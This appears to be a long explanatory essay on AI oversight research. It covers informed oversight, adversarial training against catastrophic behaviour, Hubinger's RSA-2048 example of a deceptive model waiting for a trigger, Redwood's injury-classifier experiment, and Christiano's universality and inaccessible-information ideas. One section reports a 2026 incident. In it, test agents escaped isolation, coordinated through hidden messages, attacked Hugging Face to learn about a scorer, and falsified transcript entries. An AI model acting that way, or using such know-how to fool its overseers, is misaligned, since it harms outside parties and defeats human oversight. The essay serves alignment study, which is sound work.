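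Even when judging a task is much easier than doing it, the judgments can contain errors that the policy can predict. Leike acknowledges that a person can check each bug an assistant reports, but that the assistant might not find them all. The bugs it misses matter most here because training doesn't discourage them.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is more pessimistic about alignment research, the case Leike cares about most. It expects AI agents' work to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and people may be unable to evaluate some of the agents' arguments. Even if individual results are correct, researchers could combine them into an overconfident assessment of a system's safety. The paper still lists scalable oversight as one of the two leading candidates for training agents to do alignment research reliably, so the disagreement is mainly about how much help the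 overseers will need.

Leike suggests measuring whether an AI assistant helps people find flaws. Researchers would take real responses to real prompts and make some of them subtly worse. They would then show people either the original or the flawed response, with or without the assistant, and see how often people find the flaw. This is a good way to compare assistants, but an overseer who finds 95% of the flaws that researchers insert may find far fewer in the work of a policy trained against that same overseer.

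### Penalising what the overseer doesn't understand

The overseer could give a low score to any action whose rationale it can't follow. In the invented example, it would score every impressive plan below 10. The team would lose 0.88 per plan compared with the plans people used to write, and 2 per plan if the policy would have made only good plans.

Christiano expects the loss to be much more serious in practice. He thinks intelligent behaviour often depends on actions that have good consequences for reasons that are very hard to discover. If the overseer rejects all of them, the policy has no incentive to use much of what it has learned, and a developer with a less cautious overseer will have a more capable system. If the overseer instead accepts types of action that have worked well before, it is relying on apparent success again, and the policy may have learned why an action that seemed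 to work was harmful.

It is also unclear how to apply a rule against confusing proposals, because any real action has many consequences and the overseer understands only some of them. The security team would have said it understood configuration A, which blocks the attack by refusing certain traffic. Nothing about the proposal seemed confusing, so the rule would have allowed it.

Perhaps the overseer could ask itself how much it would approve of the action if it had come up with the idea. People's own ideas also have consequences they didn't foresee, but nobody selected those ideas for their ability to get past the person's judgement. A team member who writes an impressive plan usually knows why it should work, and if the plan is bad, that is by chance. A policy's plan with the same text comes from a long search for high scores, so the old rate of one bad plan in 100 no longer applies.

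A more promising suggestion is to make the policy explain itself. Christiano considered rewarding it with the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a bonus for how informative its explanation is. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* points out that when a good explanation would lower the evaluation, the policy can do better by withholding it. In the example with plans, a bad plan scores 10.88 without an honest explanation and −100 with one, so the bonus would have to be more than 110.88. But a bonus that large makes a bad plan with a revealing explanation more rewarding than a good plan with little to reveal. The commenter on Arbital makes the same objection, that the policy would choose actions because there was a lot to say about them.

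Saunders proposes letting the overseer learn from past explanations. It scores each action before it reads the accompanying explanation, but in light of all the earlier ones, and pays a bonus only for new information. The first time the policy proposes a bad plan and explains what is wrong with it, it gets 10.88 plus the bonus. The second time, the overseer recognises the plan and gives it −100 with no bonus. Each proposal is a separate episode of training, so the policy gains nothing by holding back an explanation in order to use the trick again later. (The team should of course read the explanation before it installs anything.)

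This removes the conflict between explaining and scoring well, but only if the explanations generalise. An explanation like "This particular file disables the logs in the branch office" won't help much if the next proposal does the same thing in another file. The policy also gets the bonus only once for each type of explanation, so it has little opportunity to learn to explain well. Saunders expects there might be a period when the policy can use a deceptive strategy but can't yet explain it well enough for the overseer to recognise it.

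### Why a larger overseer may not be enough

jessicat argues that even an overseer who is smarter than the policy may not see through everything the policy does, because the policy, in choosing an action, may have thoughts that the overseer doesn't. Suppose the policy solves a sudoku that has many solutions and hands over only part of the grid. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but it will probably find a different solution, which doesn't show whether the policy's part can be completed. On a newspaper sudoku, a computer could try to fill in the rest, but on an enormous grid this could be as hard as solving the puzzle from scratch.

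In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's summary of one of Christiano's later posts gives the example of an agent that is supposed to write original literature but copies from a book. Even an overseer who reads and writes better than the agent may not be able to search every book to find the one it copied.

The overseer could look at which books the agent consulted while writing. This would expose copying from an open book, but the agent may have memorised the text during training, in which case the evidence is somewhere in its weights. More generally, training adjusts the policy's weights over a huge number of examples, and the policy picks up whatever regularities help it score well. The overseer can look at the same examples but may not pick up the same regularities. jessicat suggests letting the overseer see the policy's thought processes as well as its action. That would give the overseer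 the missing information, but only if it understood the policy's architecture well enough to read them.

The overseer needs beliefs that we would trust over the policy's, even after learning what the policy believes, a standard that Christiano calls universality. The argument for this, which Shah also summarises, is short. Let the reward be the overseer's expectation of $U(a)$, and assume that the policy always chooses the action with the higher reward. If it chooses $a_1$ over $a_2$, the overseer must expect $a_1$ to be better, and if we trust the overseer's beliefs over the policy's, we should expect that too. The argument doesn't require the overseer to be larger than the policy. A small question-answerer with information about what would happen to the branch office's logs could warn the team about configuration A, while a much larger one without that information would recommend it.

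## How would a question-answerer find catastrophic behaviour in a trained agent?

Even with a perfect reward, training mainly controls what a policy does on average in the situations it encounters. Suppose the security team scores every proposal correctly and an ordinary good proposal earns 10. In one situation in ten million, the agent would give an outsider control of the network, which the team would score at −1,000. This lowers the agent's expected score by only about 0.0001 per proposal. There is also about a 90% chance that the situation never comes up in a million steps of training, in which case the agent gets no bad score to learn from.

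### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* splits the alignment problem roughly into two parts, low stakes and handling catastrophes. In a low-stakes situation, no small number of decisions matters much. Average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Suppose the network agent decides which routine software updates to install first. If the company buys a new kind of machine, the agent may choose badly for a week, but the team retrains it on that week's decisions and loses little. But if the agent gives an outsider control of the network, the outsider can lock the team out, and the team may be unable to retrain the agent.

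Christiano also gives a formal version. Let $T$ be the number of decisions, $\rho$ the most that any one decision can matter, and $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to be at most of the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}.$$

With $\rho=1$, $k=100$ and a million decisions, the bound is 100,000 (ignoring a constant factor), or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it falls to 0.01 per decision, so the average loss from learning becomes small. But if a single decision can lose a million, the bound after 100 million decisions is 10,000 per decision, which is too large to be useful. The standard proof also requires a convex loss function, which neural networks don't have, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

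Low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. Christiano describes a world in which safeguards make every big change slow, but things get worse through many small steps that people don't understand. Retraining helps there only if the overseer can tell that the steps are bad, so it still depends on a good reward. In high-stakes settings, the team needs a good reward and also has to find a bad decision before the agent makes it.

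The team could try to have the question-answerer check every action before the agent carries it out. But in *17 - Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, an AI safety researcher, told Filan that good oversight may be very expensive, for instance because it involves running an AI system many times or consulting many people. If the team can't afford such oversight for every action in real use, the agent has to act correctly without it.

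### Searching before the agent is in use

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a way to train agents to avoid catastrophic behaviour. Its example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, an oracle can label any transcript as catastrophic or not. Once deployed, the agent can't consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure, however much reward the agent has earned.

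The oracle's job is one a question-answerer could do. Since it can also judge transcripts of events that never happened, the search for catastrophes can start before the agent touches the real network:

1. An adversary, which can be a person or another model, makes up a situation. Late at night, for example, an urgent message that seems to come from the head of security asks the agent to send an administrator password to a contractor.
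2. The agent acts in this situation on a copy of the network. If the task takes several steps, the adversary decides after each action what the agent sees next.
3. The question-answerer reads the transcript and says whether the agent did anything catastrophic.
4. If it did, the transcript goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1, and the search starts again.
5. If it didn't, the adversary tries another situation. Once the agent has got through a fixed number of them without a catastrophe, it may do a real episode.

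This is a form of adversarial training, in which a model is trained on failures that an adversary has found. In Christiano's version, the adversary is also a model that learns. It gets +1 for a catastrophic transcript and −1 for any other.

The procedure would provably converge if the agent were good at learning and the adversary could try every possible situation. But even 100 yes-or-no readings can combine into about $10^{30}$ situations, so a practical adversary has to guess where to look. The hope is that if it can't produce a catastrophe, the real world can't either. Christiano writes that the approach has serious problems and that he doesn't think it can work on its own, though other techniques may be able to make up for its weaknesses.

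The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that we could expect it to cope. A comment on *Learning with catastrophes* explains why the decision matters. Christiano assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophe, whatever happens to them. If the oracle looked only at outcomes, the adversary could always win by inventing a fire that destroys every server, and the agent would get −1 for something it couldn't have prevented. The oracle therefore needs to judge whether the agent's actions would foreseeably cause something bad.

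### Finding the situation and judging it

Earlier, the security team asked, "Is there any situation in which this agent would hand control of the network to an outsider?" Answering this requires finding such a situation and recognising that the agent's actions there amount to handing over control. A question-answerer that knows everything the agent knows is well placed to recognise this, but it may not be able to find the situation.

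An agent may not know how it would behave in situations it has never encountered. Its training may have left it with a tendency to obey any message in a certain format without it knowing that it has this tendency. Similarly, someone who has never been in a fire may not know whether they would run for the door or go back for their laptop. A truthful question-answerer might therefore reply that it knows of no situation in which the agent would behave catastrophically, and the team would be wrong to conclude that there isn't one.

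Once the adversary has produced the message and the agent has sent the password, the question-answerer needs any relevant information the agent has. For example, the agent may have learned from the traffic records that the contractor's machine has been contacting the attackers. Christiano says a person may be able to act as the oracle for a weak AI system, but a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look harmless. He therefore wants the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent and has an adequate solution to informed oversight.

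### Situations nobody can construct

In some situations, the adversary may know exactly what to look for and still be unable to produce it. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example, which he credits to Christiano, using RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the primes, but somebody probably will one day, and a deceptive model could behave well until it sees them. The model can easily recognise the primes by multiplying them together, but the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to construct a test.

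Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe a situation without producing it. For example, the adversary can propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. The method is "relaxed" because describing an input is easier than constructing one. For it to work, the adversary must be able to find a description under which the agent behaves unacceptably, if one exists, and it must still be easy enough for a good agent to behave acceptably under every description.

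"Unacceptable" is meant to be much narrower than "bad". Making an honest mistake is acceptable, as is failing to do anything interesting. No agent could meet a standard that required excellent performance under every description.

The second condition rules out descriptions like "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone", because no agent could behave well on those. Hubinger prefers to allow any description $\alpha$ and take into account how likely it is to apply in real use:

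$$\Pr(\alpha)\times\Pr(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha).$$

Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of coming across the factors while in use, and a 90% chance of handing over the network if it does. The chance of both is 1.8%, which is a serious risk. Now suppose the adversary describes the input as "an input that makes the agent hand over the network". By definition, the agent would hand over the network if it received such an input, but a good agent has almost no chance of receiving one. The adversary gains nothing from this description, so there is no need to forbid it.

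The question-answerer's job is harder here because nobody can run the agent on the missing input, so there is no transcript to read. It has to work out what the agent would do, for instance by finding the part of the network that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048. This requires tools for reading a model's internal computations that work even if the model is trying to deceive whoever uses them.

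Hubinger sees some reasons for hope. The overseer would be the model itself with extra help, so it should have whatever information the model has. Also, a condition can affect the model's behaviour only if the model has some way to test for it, so the overseer can ignore conditions the model can't detect. But if the model is misaligned, an overseer made from it may be too. Hubinger suggests, among other things, having an earlier, trusted version inspect later ones to find when the problem appeared, then retraining from just before that point.

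A model can also fail without any trigger, simply by behaving unacceptably at random on rare occasions. Hubinger works out what good behaviour in training then tells us. Suppose the chance of failure is the same at every step, in training and in use, and that before training we consider every value of it equally likely. After $n$ training steps without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next $m$ steps is

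$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

With a million clean training steps, this is about 1% for the next 10,000 steps, 50% for the next million and 91% for the next ten million. The agent is therefore fairly safe only if the company uses it for far fewer steps than it tested it for. The calculation also doesn't apply to an agent that can tell when it's in training. If the agent checks whether the date is later than anything in its training data, a million clean steps are very weak evidence of what it will do next week.

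### Injuries in fan fiction

In 2022, Ziegler led a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that tried adversarial training with a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model was given three sentences of a fan-fiction story and wrote the next one. Any sentence that introduced a new injury counted as a catastrophe. The team left the writing model unchanged and trained a classifier to recognise injuries. The system then kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one.

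The adversaries were contractors who wrote stories with an injury that they hoped the classifier would miss. They could see the classifier's score change as they edited. Because this was slow, the researchers also had GPT-3 rewrite examples in several ways. People then checked the rewrites that the classifier had accepted, which took much less time than writing new ones, and the researchers added the results to the training data.

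The team measured how often the classifier missed injuries in ordinary generated text, which Ziegler loosely connects with a deceptive agent that fails at random. They also measured how hard the classifier was to fool on purpose, which Ziegler loosely connects with a deceptive agent that waits for a sign that it is no longer in training.

Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for many nines of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on), but adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. It did make the classifier harder to fool with the kinds of attack used in training, though by less than the team might have hoped, and Ziegler thought other attacks would probably still work. But filtering out injuries did little harm to the quality of the stories.

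The experiment had a nearly ideal oracle, because a person who reads four sentences can usually tell whether somebody has been hurt. So it mainly tested the search, and how far the classifier could generalise from what the search found. Even with good human judgements, examples of some attacks didn't give general protection against others. The experiment provides no evidence about actions whose harm people can't see.

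Later researchers have tried deliberately building the failure into a model. AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) covers two Anthropic papers, including *Sleeper Agents*, in a line of research that creates misaligned models to study how the misalignment arises and whether training can remove it. Building in the failure makes a search for it easier to evaluate because the researchers know what the search should find, whereas Redwood's team couldn't know how many kinds of attack their contractors had never thought of.

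### Asking again doesn't supply a missing fact

Suppose the adversary's search goes well and produces situations in which the network agent takes a million actions, ten of them catastrophic. (These numbers are invented.) If the question-answerer flags all ten, along with 0.1% of the harmless actions, there will be about 1,000 false alarms, and about 1% of the flagged actions will be catastrophic. The false alarms are a nuisance but manageable, because people could check all the flagged actions in about 250 hours, at 15 minutes each.

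But suppose three of the ten give a contractor access to an old maintenance account. The agent has learned from the traffic records that this account can control the entire network. The question-answerer doesn't know this, and to it the three actions look like routine ones. The team could ask about every action more than once:

| Method | Catastrophes flagged | Catastrophes missed | False alarms |
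|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 7 | 3 | about 1,000 |
| Ask three times, flag if any answer is yes | 7 | 3 | about 3,000 |
| Ask twice, flag only if both answers are yes | 7 | 3 | about 1 |

The table assumes that false alarms are random and independent, so asking repeatedly can nearly eliminate them. The three misses remain because the needed fact is missing on every attempt. If the question-answerer had instead missed each catastrophe at random 30% of the time, asking three times would have reduced the expected number of misses from 3 to about 0.3.

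Setting the question-answerer to flag more actions also gives people many more to investigate. If 20,000 of the million actions give someone access to a maintenance account, and the question-answerer can't tell them apart, it can flag the three only by flagging all 20,000. Random checks would probably miss the three as well. If people thoroughly investigate 1,000 of the unflagged actions, there is a 0.3% chance that they look at any of the three.

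The team then retrains the agent, which learns not to repeat the seven catastrophic actions that the question-answerer caught. The next search finds no catastrophes, which gives the team a stronger reason to put the agent on the network. But three of the original ten remain, all of a kind that the question-answerer can't detect.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to be isolated. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning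 and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them later joined the attack.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, though this was unintentional. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They could produce the right answer by a shortcut, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject it, a check OpenAI hadn't actually set up. They then found hundreds of other agents with the same problem. An adversary would have had trouble inventing this situation, and a search that tests one agent at a time would never have produced it.

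OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the test had contributed. The main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

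Having agents' reasoning as well as their actions helps investigators work out their motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which appeared before the investigation, reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or records for about 30%. If that is right, keeping the answers somewhere safer would not have removed the main reason for the attack. But the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

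It was easier to establish that the agents knew they were doing something unintended. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the agents often wrote that they knew this, and one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A question-answerer wouldn't have needed any hidden facts to recognise that attacking an outside company was out of bounds.

The investigators studied coordination by tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them. One agent sent roughly 10% of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Such an action can look like a pointless mistake on its own, so a question-answerer would need to see the messages that led to it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,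 reasoning and collaboration* worries that future misaligned coordination won't be obvious from any single transcript, and that people will struggle to understand what is happening even when a monitoring system alerts them.

The evidence had weaknesses that would matter for any question-answerer that relies on records. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy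 of the model suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. The investigators found no sign that the model was lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

The investigation was also narrow in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only. Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the official start, but nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. They didn't investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. An unreleased research model had powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI deactivated it after the incident, so the investigators could only read what it had done and couldn't test how it would behave in new situations.

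## How much must the question-answerer know?

GPT-5.6 Sol powered some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but when it read their transcripts, it failed at least once to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. So it isn't enough to require that a question-answerer be "as good as the policy". That could refer to its skill at tasks, its average accuracy or the particular facts it knows, and a model can match the policy on one of these without matching it on the others.

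Christiano's universality standard requires beliefs that we would trust over the policy's. He calls his preliminary attempt to define this standard precisely "ascription universality". The definition has to specify what it means for a computation to believe something and when we should trust one set of beliefs over another.

### What does a computation believe?

Christiano finds out what a question-answerer believes by asking it. If it answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, then it believes there probably are.

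This doesn't work for the policy, which may never have learned to answer questions, or may give answers that don't match the information it acts on. Christiano therefore allows other ways of ascribing beliefs. We can assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position for its move to make sense. We can also look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, we can say that it knows 113,327 is prime, even if it has no way to tell us. Similarly, if the network agent redirects an office's logs only where alerts would otherwise lower its score, we can say it believes that missing logs mean fewer alerts.

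An ascription of beliefs must not itself supply the knowledge it credits to a computation. A program that answers "yes" to everything will say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be silly to credit the program with knowing the theorem. Christiano has no exact rule for which ascriptions are reasonable, and he calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition. Since there may be no single answer to what a computation "really" believes, he requires the question-answerer to know at least as much as the computation does under every reasonable ascription.

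### Whose answer would we trust?

One set of beliefs is almost never more accurate than another on every question, so that is too strict a standard for calling it better. Even learning a true fact can make some beliefs less accurate. If the team learns that the branch office has a new router, it will reasonably expect fewer outages, but it will be wrong if this router is faulty.

Christiano uses trust instead. Write $\mathbb{E}_Q$ for the question-answerer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}_C$ for those we ascribe to the policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ for our own. The question-answerer epistemically dominates the policy if, for every bounded quantity $X$,

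$$\mathbb{E}\big[X\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}_Q,\mathbb{E}_C)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_Q[X]\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}_Q,\mathbb{E}_C)\big].$$

Here $\Phi$ can be any reasonably simple piece of information about the two sets of beliefs. The equation means that however much we learn about both sets of beliefs, our best guess about $X$ is whatever we expect the question-answerer to say.

Suppose the question-answerer gives a 5% probability that an intruder in the branch office would go unnoticed after the change, while the policy's behaviour only makes sense if it puts the probability near 95%. If the policy has learned from years of traffic records and the question-answerer hasn't, we would move towards 95% on hearing both numbers, so the question-answerer does not dominate the policy. But if the question-answerer also knows that the policy is relying on an outdated diagram of the network, we might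 well stay at 5%. The question-answerer can therefore dominate the policy while disagreeing with it, provided that the policy's opinion gives us no further reason to doubt the answer.

This differs slightly from the condition in Arbital's account of informed oversight, which requires the score to be an efficient estimate relative to the policy. Efficiency requires that the policy can't predict the overseer's errors, while dominance requires that we couldn't predict them even if we knew what the policy believes. One condition can hold without the other when the policy is mistaken, for instance if it wrongly believes that the team overrates long proposals.

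Defining the standard by trust also handles lucky guesses. One very short program outputs that P equals NP (a famous open question in computer science), and another outputs that it doesn't. One of them is right, but we have no reason to believe either, so a question-answerer that is unsure whether P equals NP can still dominate both.

Defining the requirement in terms of trust makes the result depend on who is doing the trusting. If the equation holds, we must adopt the question-answerer's answer once we hear it, even where we previously thought otherwise. The question-answerer therefore has to take account of everything we know as well. Christiano's example is a debate judged by Alice, which cannot be universal from his perspective unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. The definition also doesn't guarantee that our trust is deserved. Shah points out that an answer backed by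 a convincing but invalid argument could satisfy it.

No single question-answerer can dominate every computation, because some computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore lets the question-answerer grow with the computation, ideally staying only slightly more powerful than it. In the practical version, the question-answerer can also use the computation as a hint by examining the policy's weights, activations (the numbers the policy computes along the way) and training data.

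### From trusted answers to good choices

The definition of dominance fills in details of the earlier argument that universality makes rewards safe. As before, an action's score is how good the question-answerer expects it to be, $R(a)=\mathbb{E}_Q[U(a)]$.

1. The policy chooses $a_1$ over $a_2$. Assume it always chooses the action with the higher score. Then $\mathbb{E}_Q[U(a_1)-U(a_2)]\ge 0$.
2. Let $\Phi$ contain everything relevant about what the question-answerer and the policy believe, and apply dominance with $X=U(a_1)-U(a_2)$:

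$$\mathbb{E}[U(a_1)-U(a_2)\mid\Phi]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_Q[U(a_1)-U(a_2)]\mid\Phi\big]\ge 0.$$

3. So we should also expect $a_1$ to be at least as good as $a_2$.

A weaker overseer fails at the second step. Without dominance, $\Phi$ could include the policy's belief that the branch office's logs will disappear. This belief would lower our estimate of configuration A without changing its score. Christiano gives the example of a policy that designs a computer with a hidden back door that would let an attacker take it over. If the policy knows that the back door would work, a universal overseer knows it too and gives the design a low score.

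The conclusion is about what we should expect, so an action can still turn out badly for reasons that neither the policy nor the question-answerer could have known. The argument also assumes that the policy maximises the score in every situation. This may not hold when the policy meets circumstances unlike those in training, or when the reward model has learned the scores badly.

A less obvious gap arises when the finished policy doesn't represent the reason for its behaviour. Suppose the network agent has no beliefs about alerts, but has acquired a habit of redirecting logs because configurations with that feature got high scores. The question-answerer can't learn anything about alerts from the finished policy, although the habit exists because of them. Hubinger raises a more worrying version, in which training searches for ways to betray the overseer and stores the results in the network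 as something like a lookup table, to which we wouldn't ascribe beliefs. The question-answerer therefore has to dominate the whole training process, including the selection that produced the policy. Christiano makes the same point about choosing from many computations. One of them may fool the overseer by chance, so the standard should apply to the choosing as well.

### Why compare beliefs and not performance?

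We can't tell whether an overseer meets the standard by checking that it does the policy's job at least as well as the policy. The literature and sudoku examples showed that an overseer can be better at a task and still lack a fact the policy has. Christiano's linear regression example shows that an overseer can also be worse at the task without lacking any such fact.

Suppose part of the network agent uses linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, to predict next week's alerts from this week's logins. Fitting the line by computer is far easier than choosing its slope by hand, so the program does this task much better than the security team. But Christiano thinks linear regression probably doesn't know anything you don't. A team with the same data can see what the line implies and why anyone would believe it, without a record of the order in which the computer did its multiplications.

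A commenter asked whether the overseer must understand a model completely, or only well enough to rule out anything malign. Christiano replied that it must understand what facts the model "knows", which is narrower than understanding everything the model does. The overseer also doesn't have to decide in advance which facts are sinister.

An overseer can also understand every step of a computation without learning the facts it implies. Christiano imagines a computation that predicts events in a room by simulating every atom in it, including those of two people, Alice and Bob. An overseer who knew the laws of physics could follow the calculation exactly without learning that Alice is about to lose her temper. To match the beliefs about Alice that we might ascribe to the simulation, the overseer would have to find a correspondence between arrangements of atoms and things like people and moods.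 Christiano hopes that finding this correspondence is not much harder than finding the simulation. He also admits that it is unclear how many beliefs about Alice we could reasonably ascribe to the simulation.

A good track record is not enough either. Suppose an advisory program has given the team accurate answers for three years. Its method may work, or it may contain a planner that tells the truth to gain the team's trust and exploit it later. The record fits both explanations equally well. In the second case, the question-answerer must know about the plan to dominate the program, even though the plan has not yet affected any of the answers.

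### Facts nobody can check

The hidden plan is an example of what Christiano (2020) calls "inaccessible information", meaning facts that a model may use in its predictions but that no available check can confirm. His main example is a model that predicts what Alice will say. We can compare its predictions with her actual words, but if it makes them by representing her thoughts, we can't compare that representation with anything.

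Christiano defines information as accessible if we can check it directly, using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that gives us checkable information would also give us this information. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might turn out to be an accurate simulation that we can run for a year. Christiano is unsure how often models will transfer like this. He expects it to fail for Alice's thoughts, because a model that uses them to predict her words would still need extra machinery to describe them in language we understand. A commenter adds that even correct transfer may not help much, because we couldn't tell it from incorrect transfer without some reason to trust it.

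Many things that matter to the security team are inaccessible. It is harder to check whether a computer has been compromised than to check what its screen displays. The team also can't always check whether an argument is correct, even though they can check whether they find it convincing. What is accessible also depends on which checks they have the resources to run. Whether configuration A would hide an intruder is accessible if they simulate a break-in on a copy of the network. Whether a contractor is secretly working for the attackers may be inaccessible, even if the agent has learned to recognise the signs.

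Universality requires the question-answerer to match everything the policy knows, including inaccessible facts. For those facts, the team can't establish that a question-answerer meets the standard by comparing its answers with the truth. Eliciting latent knowledge, covered in its own section below, is the problem of training a question-answerer to report these facts anyway.

### Is it necessary to know everything?

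The argument about rewards would work if the question-answerer knew everything the policy knows. That much knowledge may or may not be necessary, and the main reason for wanting it is an analogy with games.

In noughts and crosses, suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could steal it by putting a mark anywhere and then playing as if they were second. The extra mark can't hurt them, and if the strategy calls for a square they have already taken, they can play anywhere. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

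Christiano applied the idea to competition between people and AI systems in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The hope is that for any strategy an AI could use to gain influence for its own ends, people have a corresponding strategy that gains as much influence for theirs. Barnes said in her interview with Filan that if a model knows something it could use to advance some goal, people could use the same knowledge to advance human flourishing and stay in control. For example, an agent that knows an old maintenance account controls the whole network could use the account to take over, but a company that also knows this can close the account.

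People can only steal a strategy if they can recognise the version that serves them. Christiano worries about a world in which "this plan produces a lot of paperclips" is accessible and "this plan leaves people in a good position" is not. He compares people in that world to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities, and so would use up everything it couldn't measure, including customer goodwill and code quality. People need one particular quantity to be accessible in order to do well, whereas any accessible ambitious goal is enough to make an AI dangerous.

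This is a good argument that people are at a disadvantage when they lack knowledge their competitors have, but a weaker argument that they need all of a policy's knowledge. Barnes herself called it "a bit less clear" whether knowing everything is necessary. The network agent may know hundreds of facts about compressing log files that would be no help in taking over a company, and the security team can safely remain ignorant of them. One commenter also doubts that extracting the knowledge would be enough. They think there is probably an inherent trade-off between safety and performance, so any method of extraction would either slow people down or expose them to new attacks. If so, people could know everything their competitors' systems know and still lose to them.

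### Asking for less

The proof about rewards doesn't use all of universality either. It applies dominance only to $U(a_1)-U(a_2)$, the difference in value between two actions. The question-answerer could know less than the policy about compressing files and still give the right reward, as long as what it doesn't know has no bearing on which action is better. This is the goal of informed oversight, which requires only knowledge that bears on whether the policy's action is good. In practice, this may only modestly reduce what the question-answerer must know. Before the team knew how log settings affect alerts, it would have thought log settings could be ignored.

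A narrower standard requires only the facts that drive the agent's choice. Barnes and Christiano's specific requirement, that a model disclose the consequences that lead it to recommend a plan, is close to this. It would expose the lost logs. But suppose the agent also knows that the change will delay the staff's pay by a day, and this affects neither its score nor its choice. A question-answerer that reported only what drove the choice could leave the delay out. Training doesn't favour proposals for having such side effects, so in that respect they are less dangerous than the lost logs. They can still be serious, and the policy has no incentive to avoid them if nobody penalises them.

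ARC, the Alignment Research Center, describes a tool called mechanistic anomaly detection that might require even less knowledge. It would determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". Alerts normally fall because an attack has stopped, but under configuration A they also fall because one office has stopped sending its logs. A detector could warn the team that the good result has an unusual cause, even if it couldn't show what the difference meant for intruders. The detector doesn't replace a reward, and ARC lists it as an optional ingredient alongside a separate function that scores how good outputs are.

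The team could also limit the questions to harms it can specify, such as an outsider gaining control. In the formula for dominance, $X$ would then be 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and the team would need to trust the question-answerer over the policy only on whether the harm occurs. With Saunders's large penalties, even a method that detects the harm only occasionally can be enough. But a short list of questions can still require a lot of knowledge. To say whether an action gives an outsider control, the question-answerer must know about the old maintenance account, and perhaps about the contractor's connections too.

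In 2025, Google DeepMind set out its own standard, called amplified oversight. It aims for oversight as close as possible to what a person would provide if they understood all the reasons the AI system produced its output. In the branch-office case, that person would know that the agent chose configuration A partly because it reduces alerts, and would give that choice a lower score.

This definition is closer to knowing what drives a choice than to universality. It starts from a particular output, so it doesn't clearly cover knowledge that the system has but didn't use. It also relies on an imagined person's judgement, including how that person would weigh the consequences, whereas universality is only about whose beliefs to trust and leaves the value function $U$ to be supplied. The imagined person is an ideal, so real overseers would need help from AI systems to approximate that person's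 verdict. One of the researchers behind the definition expects that, when such systems are in use, debates between models will serve as audits that people can hold after an agent has acted. An audit could lead people to retrain or withdraw the agent, but it would come too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

The table lists what each standard would secure if a question-answerer met it, assuming that the policy responds to its rewards as intended and that someone else finds the situations in which the agent might fail.

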